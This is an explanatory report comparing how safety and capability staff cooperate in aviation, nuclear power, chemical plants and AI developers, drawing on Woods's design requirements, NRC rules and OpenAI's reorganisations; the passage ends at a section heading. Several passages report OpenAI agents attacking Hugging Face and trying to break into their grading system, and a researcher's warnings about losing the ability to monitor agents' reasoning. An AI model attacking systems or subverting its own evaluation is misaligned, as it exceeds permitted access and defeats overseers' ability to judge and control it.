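# How safety and capability staff work together in other industries, and what AI developers can learn from it

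## What safety staff and capability staff do, and why AI developers look to other industries

Firms that make aircraft, medicines or reactors employ some people to make the product perform and others to keep it from hurting anyone. Over decades, the two groups have developed habits and rules for working together, many of them after accidents. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now employ both kinds of staff too, but they have done so for much less time and have few settled rules.

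Capability staff mainly work to make a product do more, do it faster or reach users sooner. In AI, they train models and extend what those models can do. Safety staff mainly work to find, reduce or judge the harm a product could do. The roles overlap, since many engineers do some of each and, especially in AI, research meant to make a product safer often makes it more useful too.

At an aircraft maker, a capability engineer might reshape a wing so that the aircraft burns less fuel, and a safety engineer might work out what the aircraft would do if one sensor gave the flight controls a false reading. At a drug company, a medicinal chemist changes a molecule so that it binds more tightly to its target, while a toxicologist gives the compound to animals at increasing doses to learn which organ it damages first.

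At an AI developer, a capability researcher chooses data and sets up a training run so that the next model can finish longer programming jobs on its own. A safety researcher then tries to make that model misbehave. She asks it for something dangerous, rewords the request, spreads it over a long conversation, and records when the model stops refusing. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes this practice, called red-teaming, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Safety jobs at these firms vary. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems until July 2026, oversaw tests for dangerous abilities. Heidecke's colleague David Robinson helped produce system cards, the documents that describe the company's models, according to Mint's *Who is David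 Robinson?*.

### What the groups need from each other, and where their interests part

A safety engineer who wants to know how a flight computer fails has to learn how it works from the people who designed it. They remember which part they changed last month, which test they ran only once, and which assumption everyone made because the deadline was close, and much of this is never written down.

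Safety staff depend even more on capability staff in AI, because nobody designs a model in advance the way an engineer designs a valve. Developers train it and find out afterwards what it can do, so safety staff need to know what went into the training and what oddities the training team noticed. They also need this information early. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement by the British government body that tests advanced models, says that risks now emerge during development itself. A safety check on the finished product would have come too late for one such incident in 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

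Capability staff need safety staff because somebody else has to accept the product. Regulators must certify an aircraft type before airlines can carry passengers in it, and must approve a medicine before drug companies can sell it. An engineer who designs a better wing or a chemist who finds a better molecule therefore needs the evidence that safety staff assemble. AI developers mostly need trust instead, from customers, governments and their own employees. This is a looser requirement than a certificate, because a company can release a model while some of those people still have doubts.

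The interests of safety and capability staff conflict over time, money and the admission of defects. Another month of testing delays the capability team by a month. A backup sensor adds weight, and a second animal study adds expense. The capability team bears these burdens now, while the harm these measures prevent is uncertain, lies in the future and would mostly fall on other people. Admitting a defect is harder still, because finding one is a success for the safety engineer but reflects badly on the designer's past year of work.

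Schedule pressure is the influence of deadlines, cost and competition on technical judgement. It usually changes how engineers judge a danger, and rarely leads to an order to ignore one. For example, an engineer who would have called a test result worrying in January might call it acceptable in June, three weeks before launch. Safety staff feel this pressure too, because they work for the same company and may own its shares.

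Capability staff can have a legitimate case against delay, because delay can also lead to deaths. Grace (2022) writes in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, and she attributes 500,000 deaths a year worldwide to the bacterium. The people harmed by a cautious decision are hard to identify, and nobody holds an inquiry when a medicine never becomes available.

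In November 2026, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks. It also said it had moved more than 100 employees from its main capability teams to security and to alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no safety incident had forced the delay. If the transfers went as Anthropic describes, they illustrate that capability and safety are jobs the same person can hold one after the other.

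### Why AI developers look to other industries

People who argue about how to run an AI company have mostly had to take their examples from other industries, and which industry they choose depends on what they want. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He wanted a mandatory check before release, similar to the US Federal Aviation Administration's. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and the government could block a model that failed.

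*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, starts with the examples of weapons and reactors. It objects that outside researchers usually arrive after something has gone wrong, whereas the Pentagon stations inspectors in its contractors' factories while the work is going on. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that a former OpenAI safety lead also used nuclear power as a model and wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

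None of these people is a neutral judge of which comparison fits. Amodei runs a company that his proposed rules would govern, and airplanes are regulated much less strictly than plutonium. He does say that the airplane comparison may stop fitting, and that the strongest systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

The aviation model also has a more practical problem. A certificate is only as good as the tests behind it, and engineers know how to load a wing until it breaks. AI developers are much less sure of their tests. Business Standard reports that in November 2026 Anthropic published a paper on the gaps in current tests, arguing that a single question or a count of refusals may not reveal how a model behaves in real use. A regulator who copied the aviation procedure today would be issuing certificates without tests as reliable as aviation's.

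The proposals also concentrate on what governments should do to companies. Older industries also have experience of how the two groups help and hinder each other in their daily work. Some of it comes from high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer accidents than the hazards would suggest, and some comes from firms that managed this relationship badly.

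### The "fossil fuel community"

An aircraft maker can assume that its safety engineers want the aircraft to fly, but an AI developer cannot be as sure that its safety staff want its systems built, because some people who work on AI safety think that nobody should build the most powerful systems yet. Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, asks readers to imagine that oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Shell would handle capabilities, and Greenpeace and the Sierra Club would handle safety. Occasionally a climate protester would get bored and go to work in the coal industry, and people from both sides would attend the same parties.

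He wrote that AI worked this way. DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest AI developers, also had two of the biggest safety teams. Safety researchers who left OpenAI had founded Anthropic, a third developer.

After making the situation look absurd, Alexander largely defended it. He first argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would most hurt the companies capable of shame, and that they would lose their lead to firms that cared less. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook in 2044. The argument depends heavily on these dates, which he admitted he had made up. A four-year delay may not be worth letting a careless company get there first, but he conceded that a thirty-year delay might allow enough progress in safety research to change the answer.

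His other arguments concern the benefits of friendly relations with AI companies. The companies funded their safety teams well and gave them the newest models to study. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety work, but if relations turned hostile they might come to see its advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to common rules, for instance on publishing dangerous results. Later events give this last hope some support. When Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed, though only after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the industry.

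The need for access can also discourage safety researchers from objecting. If they see the newest models because they are on good terms with the company, the researcher with the most serious objection has the most to lose by raising it. A reader of Alexander's essay therefore has to ask whether closeness lets safety staff influence decisions or only watch other people make them.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from the research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, explains the closeness differently. In its account, the two camps mix because both believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) is the best tool for reaching it. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make such a system share human values.

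The reply sorts environmentalists by their attitude to energy. Some want less economic activity altogether. Some want plentiful energy from other sources, such as sunlight or nuclear power. Others accept that fossil fuels will stay and try to make them cleaner, with scrubbers for coal smoke and pipelines that spill less. On this view, AI safety researchers resemble the advocates of clean fossil fuel, so it is unsurprising when one of them joins or founds an AI company. The reply calls for more people who, like the solar and nuclear advocates, want progress, but who refuse to treat artificial general intelligence as inevitable.

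If that is right, close work between safety and capability staff has a drawback that changing reporting lines would not remove, because both groups would share the assumption that most needs checking. A pipeline engineer can make a pipeline safer but is badly placed to say whether anyone should drill. Can people who share a goal be trusted to say when to stop? Older industries differ on this. Aircraft makers rarely ask whether people should fly, but drug companies ask whether each compound should go any further, and they abandon most of them.

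The reply rests on one writer's impression of a community, not a survey, and it is hard to reconcile with Alexander's remark that many safety people believe delay offers the best chance. Grace, who also wrote for AI Impacts, is one of them. She argued that calling for caution does not betray colleagues on the capability side, since most of them do not want a catastrophe either, and that it is strange to call it cooperation when one side keeps building and the other keeps quiet. Safety advocates might well suffer for speaking up, but in her view they should state that as a prediction ("we might get punished") instead of making a moral charge of defection.

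The same dispute extends to whole companies. Amodei says that a careful developer can start a "race to the top". He says recruits who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the firms they turned down, and those firms become interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that this happens, but objects that Anthropic also races to build the most powerful systems, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

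### Four ways to arrange the work

Embedded safety staff work inside the team that builds or runs the product. They hear about a design change the day it happens, but their next promotion may depend on the person whose product they are judging.

An independent safety function is a safety group whose budget, pay and promotions do not depend on the manager of the product it judges. Its members can object with less personal risk, but they tend to learn of problems later.

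A company can also put safety staff on the product team and have a separate group check their work or make decisions about their careers.

Outside reviewers work for another organisation, such as a regulator, an industry body or an evaluation firm. Managers at the company under review cannot promote or sack them, though they can often limit what the reviewers see.

AI developers' use of the word "embedded" can be confusing. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI developer, with access close to an employee's, but counts as an outside reviewer. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Later that month, the evaluation firm Apollo Research proposed rules for the role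 in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It took many of these rules from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

| Industry | Arrangement it illustrates | What that looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Drug development | Embedded safety staff | Toxicologists sit on the team that develops the compound |
| Chemical plants | Embedded safety staff | Designers, operators and safety specialists search a design for hazards together |
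| Aircraft manufacture | Embedded safety staff and an outside reviewer | The regulator lets some of the maker's own employees approve parts of the design |
| Online software | Both together | Reliability engineers and developers agree beforehand how much failure will halt new releases |
| Naval submarines | Independent safety function | An office outside the building programme owns the technical requirements |
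| Spaceflight | Independent safety function, and the price of a weak one | Deadlines and budgets reach the engineers who judge the risk |
| Clinical trials | Outside reviewers | Independent experts see the running results and can recommend stopping |
| Nuclear power | Outside reviewers | The industry's own body sends teams to inspect plants |
| Banking | Outside reviewers | Government supervisors work inside large banks |
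| AI developers | A mixture, still changing | In-house safety teams, with embedded evaluators promised since September 2026 |

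## Deciding where safety staff sit and whom they report to

An AI developer that hires safety staff has to decide whose meetings they attend and who sets their pay. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, congressional staff who were checking NASA's plans for a better safety office asked David Woods, an Ohio State University researcher who studies how people run complex systems, how to design a safety organisation that works. His answer, in *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012; first published in 2006), was that the organisation has to be independent, involved, informed and informative.

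### Woods's four requirements

An independent group can tell senior managers that their assumptions about risk are wrong. Woods thought that to do this, the group needs funding that doesn't pass through headquarters and leaders who are chosen by, and accountable to, people outside the normal chain of command. He expected senior managers to try to dominate the group sooner or later, and he wanted it to have the means to resist before they tried.

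An involved safety group takes part in ordinary decisions. It might be responsible for technical standards, decide who gets a waiver from them, sit on reviews of whether a vehicle is ready, and define what counts as an anomaly.

An informed group finds out for itself how people do the work, which often differs from how managers imagine it. A procedure may require two people to check a setting, but on the night shift one person checks it and signs for both. An informative group uses such findings to change what managers believe and where they spend money. Woods's hardest test here is whether the group can name and rank the weak spots that deserve investment.

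Safety staff need both independence and involvement, but each makes the other harder to maintain. A safety engineer who helps shape a plan finds it harder to call the plan a mistake, while managers who dislike an independent engineer's questions can stop inviting her to meetings. Seniority does not solve this, since a safety chief with influence over the chief executive may still have lost touch with operations. Woods therefore asked for a "quasi-independent" group, far enough away to question decisions and close enough to know what is going on.

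Woods called the usual failure of safety groups "cold water and an empty gun". The group throws cold water on the work by raising a doubt and stopping it. Its gun is empty because, when the manager in charge asks how to fix the problem without missing the deadline, it has nothing to offer. After a few rounds of this, managers work around the group. Woods proposed giving the group a substantial budget of its own, which could pay for new training in how to respond to anomalies, for example. But safety spending matters most when the company can least afford it. Safety groups tend to be bold just after an accident and to lose influence as the memory fades. Woods says this happened at NASA before both shuttle disasters.

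Woods drew these requirements from accident investigations and did not measure whether organisations that meet all four have fewer accidents. He found some support in the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that local users could manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems well when several authorities overlapped and no single one gave all the orders. If the same is true of safety, a company does not have to put all its safety staff in one place. American nuclear regulators had acted on a similar idea about 25 years earlier.

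### The nuclear answer after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. They believed this for more than two hours, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift suspected the valve. By then part of the core was melting. *Issue 134*, by the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), names human error as a major contributor to the accident.

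The commission wanted engineers on site to do two jobs that nobody at the plant had done well. They would diagnose accidents as they happened, and study problems at their own and other plants before those problems led to accidents. The NRC required plants to have a shift technical advisor, and classed this as a staffing requirement. According to the NRC's *Task I.A*, the aim was to have enough qualified people on every shift to deal with a reactor whose condition was changing fast. The advisor had a degree or equivalent training in engineering or science, and had studied how the plant would behave in an accident. In an emergency, the advisor gave advice to the shift supervisor while the operators ran the controls.

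Plants that were then applying for an operating licence also had to set up an independent safety engineering group. The NRC's list of post-accident requirements, published in 1980, required at least five full-time engineers at the plant. They watched operations and maintenance, read reports of trouble elsewhere, and recommended changes to procedures and equipment. They reported to a senior technical official off site, outside the chain of command for power production. They did not sign off on the plant's daily work, because that would have drawn them into the organisation they were judging. The NRC's guidance for its own reviewers likewise kept the group's functions separate from others at the plant.

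So a new plant had one engineer in the control room and five down the corridor who reported to someone else. Not every plant kept a separate advisor. Utilities could save a post by giving the advisor's duties to a senior operator already licensed to direct the crew. A letter in the NRC files shows that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the agency's panel of outside experts, initially endorsed this, though its members noted that it moved away from an advisor independent of the operations staff. NRC staff expected the change to bring engineers and operators into closer contact and improve diagnosis during the shift.

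By August 1984 the committee had doubts about the dual role. In a reply to its chairman, Jesse Ebersole, the NRC (1984) summarized his worry that an advisor who held it would lose an independent, "diverse" perspective. This perspective mattered at Three Mile Island, where the operators had the skill to close the valve but lacked someone who had not spent two hours believing the wrong explanation. An advisor who was also directing the crew as senior operator would have spent those hours with them.

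The commission went ahead in October 1985 and let plants either keep a separate advisor or combine the role with that of a senior operator. The NRC required anyone holding both roles to be qualified for both and to have a relevant degree or a professional licence. According to the NRC's *Issue 175*, the agency encouraged plants to combine the posts when it wrote to them in 1986 to ask which option they would take. Serious accidents are too rare for any plant's record to show whether an advisor who is also a senior operator diagnoses them less well than a separate one.

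The title of shift technical advisor is still in use, and the NRC's training manual *Conduct of Operations* lists the advisor in the control-room crew with the shift manager and the unit supervisor. For reactors licensed under newer rules, known as Part 53, the NRC asks applicants to justify their staffing by analysing what people in the control room have to do, instead of using a fixed table of operators. During the 1990s the commission allowed plants to remove the independent engineering group from their licence conditions and give its work to other reviewers. The role involved in operations has thus survived more fully than the independent one.

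### Dean Ball's case against separate safety teams

AI developers faced the same question in May 2024, when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team. The company had set up the team less than a year earlier to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

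The policy writer Dean Ball defended the closure in Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*. He argued that a separate safety team acts as an internal regulator, which easily creates an "us vs. them" dynamic. Product engineers then stop cooperating and discount even correct warnings, in his view. He cited the shuttles Challenger and Columbia. In both cases, safety staff had raised the problem that later destroyed the vehicle, but managers had treated safety as a box to tick. Ball also thought that separate teams can become narrow, and that those at the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and the Fukushima nuclear plant had concentrated on complying with regulations and missed larger hazards. He acknowledged that all four disasters had complex causes.

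Ball also argued that in AI, the same work can serve both safety and capability, so separating the two groups of staff would divide that work. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training, as a safety technique, but it also made ChatGPT useful to the public. Ball granted that "some centralized safety oversight is essential", so he objected to relying on a separate team alone.

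One reader who replied on Hyperdimensional wrote that the ignored warnings in the shuttle examples are evidence against ignoring a safety team, but don't show that a company without one is safer. Another said that Ball had misdescribed Superalignment, which did research and didn't police anyone. A third argued that a company can make safety everyone's job and still fund a team to look for things that people busy with a product would miss. One reader also asked how Ball could know that OpenAI was really spreading safety work across the company.

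Ball answered that he wanted safety staff throughout the company, and that Leike had just lost an internal power struggle and was not a reliable narrator. He wrote that he would be more impressed by a single example of a model behaving as people worried about catastrophe had predicted. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes much closer to such an example than anything he could have known about in 2024, but it does not show that a separate safety team would have prevented the attack.

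Whether moving safety staff into the product team helps depends on why managers ignore them. If the reason is that the staff are strangers who raise objections late, the move should help. If it is that managers face no consequences for overruling them, the move helps much less, and the company may lose the one group whose job was to object. The shuttle accidents fit both explanations. Woods blamed pressure to produce, along with information scattered across departments and too few checks between different teams. Ball's remedy addresses the scattered information but doesn't protect safety staff from the pressure.

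### OpenAI's reorganisations, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI kept moving in the direction that Ball favoured. After closing Superalignment, it closed its AGI Readiness team in the autumn of 2024 and moved the members into other groups. By then, many of its researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, as Fortune (2024) reported. A spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" crucial. In 2025 OpenAI put safety governance under one committee, the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal.

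In February 2026 OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo describes as the apparent successor to Superalignment, and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July, days before news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, would also leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left that summer too. The departures alone prove little, since OpenAI was also losing commercial executives. But such frequent changes of leader make it harder for a safety group to keep track of its past objections.

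The largest change of reporting line came with Heidecke's exit. OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, previously its head of alignment, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, reported to her. According to Stan, this was the second time in under two years that the company had put safety under a research leader.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained the change in a memo reported by Wired and quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wrote that safety work had become harder than ever to coordinate because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them closer together. He also told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

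This is a good argument for involvement. If a model reaches the public weeks after training ends, a safety team that starts work at the end of training has almost no time. Chen's reasons do not address independence, however. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, an article in the newsletter AI Datum Point, says that safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen therefore sits at the top of the safety line and also runs the research organisation that trains the models. Glaese's background in alignment may make her a sympathetic boss, but Woods's requirement concerns who can remove the head of safety, and that does not depend on who holds the job this year. Woods also expected safety margins to shrink under the kind of faster cadence that Chen cites.

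In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI disputes the report. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed countermeasures. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* relays the claim that senior staff in other teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* adds that the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed on to study AI systems that improve themselves.

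An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom OpenAI now called its head of safety. The company gave ETV Bharat the same denial (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Constantin points out that both sides agree the work was divided by subject, so the disagreement is largely about whether specialists in different teams who share a boss are still a team. It matters more to an outsider whether somebody looks at the risks together. If an agent breaks into a computer system to get round a test of its own abilities, that is both a cyber problem and a control problem,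 and each specialist might assume it is the other's responsibility.

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that sits outside this chain of command. The committee, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, has the final say on releases, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. In September Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was to sit on the committee. He said on joining that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. On paper, the committee has the independence that the July reporting line lacks. But a board committee still depends on staff to tell it what is happening, so the treatment of those staff is important.

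In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that managers had attributed his dismissal to how he communicated with METR and put nothing in writing. He believed the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* (Financial Express) prints a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who replied that an investigation had found violations of the rules on sensitive information and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns".

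Nobody outside OpenAI can settle which account is right. OpenAI's own managers investigated, judged and announced the case, so a colleague wondering whether to object to something could not tell a fair decision from an unfair one. A personnel panel that reported to Kolter's committee could have given the remaining staff a reason to believe the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but those agreements do not change who can dismiss an employee.

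### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has changed what its people work on more than whom they report to. In August 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, three months before it transferred staff from its main capability teams. Engineers who built a product know where its weak points are, and a transfer like this brings that knowledge to safety work. It does little to make the work independent, because the executives who moved the engineers can move them back. Privacy and reliability are also quite different from the catastrophic risks that Superalignment and Preparedness studied.

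Google DeepMind had a mixed structure, though Ball's essay lists it among the companies that had folded separate safety teams into product-focused ones. In 2024 the company put researchers on the safety of future, more general systems in the same organisation as the staff who do safety training for its Gemini models, under Anca Dragan. It also had review groups, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence that Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, led as of 2025. Having senior company staff on such councils can give safety questions weight, but the members' careers depend on the firm whose work they review.

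### Scoring two arrangements

The table uses Woods's requirements to score OpenAI's safety teams as they have stood since July 2026 and the nuclear safety engineering group as the NRC first required it. OpenAI's teams only roughly count as embedded, since some remain separate units inside the research organisation. The scores are judgements based on the published structures, and someone with access to either workplace might change them.

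| Requirement | OpenAI's safety teams (embedded) | Signs of failure | Nuclear safety engineering group (independent) | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Weak: the line runs through Glaese to the chief research officer, though a board committee decides on releases | Objections soften between the first draft and the launch document; people who delay a launch stop getting promoted | Strong: reports away from the site, outside the chain of command for producing power | The plant manager starts to choose its members; its budget shrinks after a quiet year |
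| Involved | Strong in intention: Chen promised an early role in decisions | Safety staff learn the launch date from the product team | Fair: on site every day, but signs nothing | Operators send it papers after the decision |
| Informed | Fair: specialists work close to the models, but each covers one subject | Every specialist reports no problem and nobody has examined the combination | Strong: watches the work and reads reports from other plants | Its engineers count completed forms and seldom enter the control room |
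| Informative | Unproven: new leaders, and little public evidence of what they have changed | Reports list the tests a model passed and recommend nothing | Fair: makes detailed recommendations but cannot spend money on them | Recommendations wait for months without an answer |

A manager can check most of these signs in existing records. For each of the last five launches, she lists when safety staff first had access to the model, when they first objected in writing, what changed as a result, and who made the final decision. If access always came early but nothing ever changed, the staff are involved but not independent, and the easiest fix is to have somebody outside the product line decide their pay and promotion. If the objections were strong but came after the decision, the group needs a routine task that other teams' work depends on, such as granting waivers from a technical standard.

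## Analysing hazards jointly during design: aviation and chemical plants

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a product could cause harm, done before anyone operates it. Aircraft makers need one to certify a design, and American law requires one from companies that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. The analysis gives safety staff a routine task that other people's work depends on. It also makes designers, who tend to focus on how the product will work, share what they know with people whose job is to consider how it could fail.

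### The steps of an aircraft safety assessment

Airliner makers commonly follow two guidelines from SAE International, an engineering society. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development of an aircraft's systems, and *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety assessment that runs alongside it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes evidence the FAA will accept. A maker may propose another method if it can satisfy the regulator.

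Suppose a team is designing an airliner that uses electronic controls to move its elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the nose up or down. The team starts by listing what the aircraft and each of its systems must do, such as controlling pitch. The designers can list the intended functions from memory, and the safety engineers add duties that people don't usually think of as functions, such as keeping the elevators still when no pilot has commanded them to move.

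The team then asks what would happen if each function failed. The FAA wants them to consider malfunction as well as loss, and to account for the phase of flight, bad conditions and outside events such as lightning or a bird strike. Designers know how fast the nose would drop at a given speed, and safety engineers raise more dangerous cases, such as the controls failing just before touchdown or while the cockpit display shows nothing wrong.

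Next, the team puts each failure in one of five severity classes. The lowest covers inconvenience with no effect on safety, and the one above it, "minor", covers things like a slightly busier crew. The other three, with the FAA's definitions condensed, are:

| Class | Effect | How rare it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or a significantly busier crew, possibly with injuries | May happen several times across a number of aircraft of the type, but probably not to any given one |
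| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | May happen a few times in the whole life of every aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Should never happen in the whole life of every aircraft of the type |

Losing all control of pitch is catastrophic, but the severity of other failures depends on how quickly the crew responds. A failure that a pilot can correct within four seconds may kill everyone on board if she needs twelve. Designers know how much time she has, and safety engineers ask how the designers arrived at their figure for her reaction time. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress instructed the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of pilot response times.

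The severity class determines the probability limit. For a catastrophic failure, Sassofia (2024), a training firm, gives the European limit as an average of one in a billion per flight hour, and American engineers work to the same figure. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives it from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems combined. It assumes, as a round number, that a large aircraft has 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. Neither group chooses the limit for a particular aircraft, so they don't have to argue about it as the launch date approaches.

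Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. The team has to work out the rate for the whole from the rates of its parts, so it divides the limit among subsystems. The designers propose an arrangement, such as two control channels that can each move the elevators alone. The safety engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces the disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and use it to calculate how often each part may fail.

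Software does not wear out as a pump does. Its faults are mistakes people made while specifying or writing it, which the FAA classes as errors rather than failures. The team therefore gives each piece of software an assurance level instead of a failure rate. According to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, a guide from the software vendor Jama Software, the level depends on the severity of the failure and the system's architecture, and it determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

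Once the equipment exists, designers replace their estimates with test results and measured failure rates, and safety engineers work back up from the parts to check that the total is still under the limit. Throughout the process, both groups look for any single cause that could make several parts fail at once.

### Two channels and one shared cause

If each channel fails once in 100,000 flight hours and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1/100,000 squared, or one in 10 billion. That is a tenth of the limit.

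Now suppose that one failure in every hundred has a cause that stops both channels. With each channel failing at a rate of one in 100,000 per hour, these shared failures occur at one in 10 million per hour, which is 100 times the limit. If λ is the failure rate of one channel and β is the fraction of failures that stop both, the hourly chance of losing both is roughly λ² + βλ. Here the second term is 1,000 times the first. A third channel would not help if the same cause stopped it too. For two channels to meet the limit, shared causes would have to account for fewer than about one failure in 11,000.

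Only the designers know whether the channels could fail from a shared cause. A safety engineer may see two separate boxes on the drawing, while the electrical engineer knows that a late change to save weight put both on one power supply, and the programmers know that both run the same code library. The safety engineer brings a list of possible shared causes to ask about, much of it drawn from past accidents: power, cooling, software, wiring routes, suppliers, and servicing by the same mechanic on the same night. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the damage disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to steer. More than 100 people died. The FAA now deals with bursting engines under separate rules, outside this calculation.

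Besides the arithmetic, the FAA requires designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. It treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the maker, who knows the design, can show that they are independent. A design is therefore unacceptable if the failure of one power supply would stop both channels, even if that would happen only once in a trillion hours.

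The time between checks also matters. Suppose one channel can fail without triggering a warning, and mechanics test it every 1,000 flight hours. When the other channel fails, an average of 500 hours will have passed since the last test, so there is about a 0.5% chance that the first channel has already failed. The crew would lose both channels at a rate of five in 100 million per hour, fifty times the limit, even with no shared cause. Mechanics would have to test the channel about every 20 hours to meet the limit. The designers know which failures the built-in monitor misses, and the airline's maintenance staff know whether a test every 20 hours is realistic.

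### Guide words in a chemical plant

In the 1960s, engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which examines a chemical plant by following the pipes that connect its vessels. A small group goes through the plant's detailed drawings together. It usually includes a leader, a note-taker, the process designer, an instrument engineer, and people who operate and maintain similar equipment.

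The leader picks one section of the plant and asks the designer what it is supposed to do, such as carry 50 litres of a reactive liquid a minute from a storage tank to a reactor. She then applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention. The simplest are "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and others include "as well as" (something extra in the pipe) and "other than" (the wrong substance). For each deviation that makes sense, the group asks what could cause it, what would follow, what protects against it, and whether that protection is enough.

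"More flow" would make the reactor too hot, but the designer has sized the cooling for it. The group spends longer on "reverse flow". If pressure in the reactor rose above the pressure in the pipe, the reactor's contents could flow back into the storage tank, which has no cooling. The designer points to a check valve, which lets liquid through in one direction only. The operator says that this liquid leaves a gummy deposit that makes such valves stick half open within months. The designer could not have learned that from the drawing, and without the guide word the operator might never have thought to mention it. The group asks for an automatic shut-off valve and records who has to provide it.

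### The American rule on who takes part

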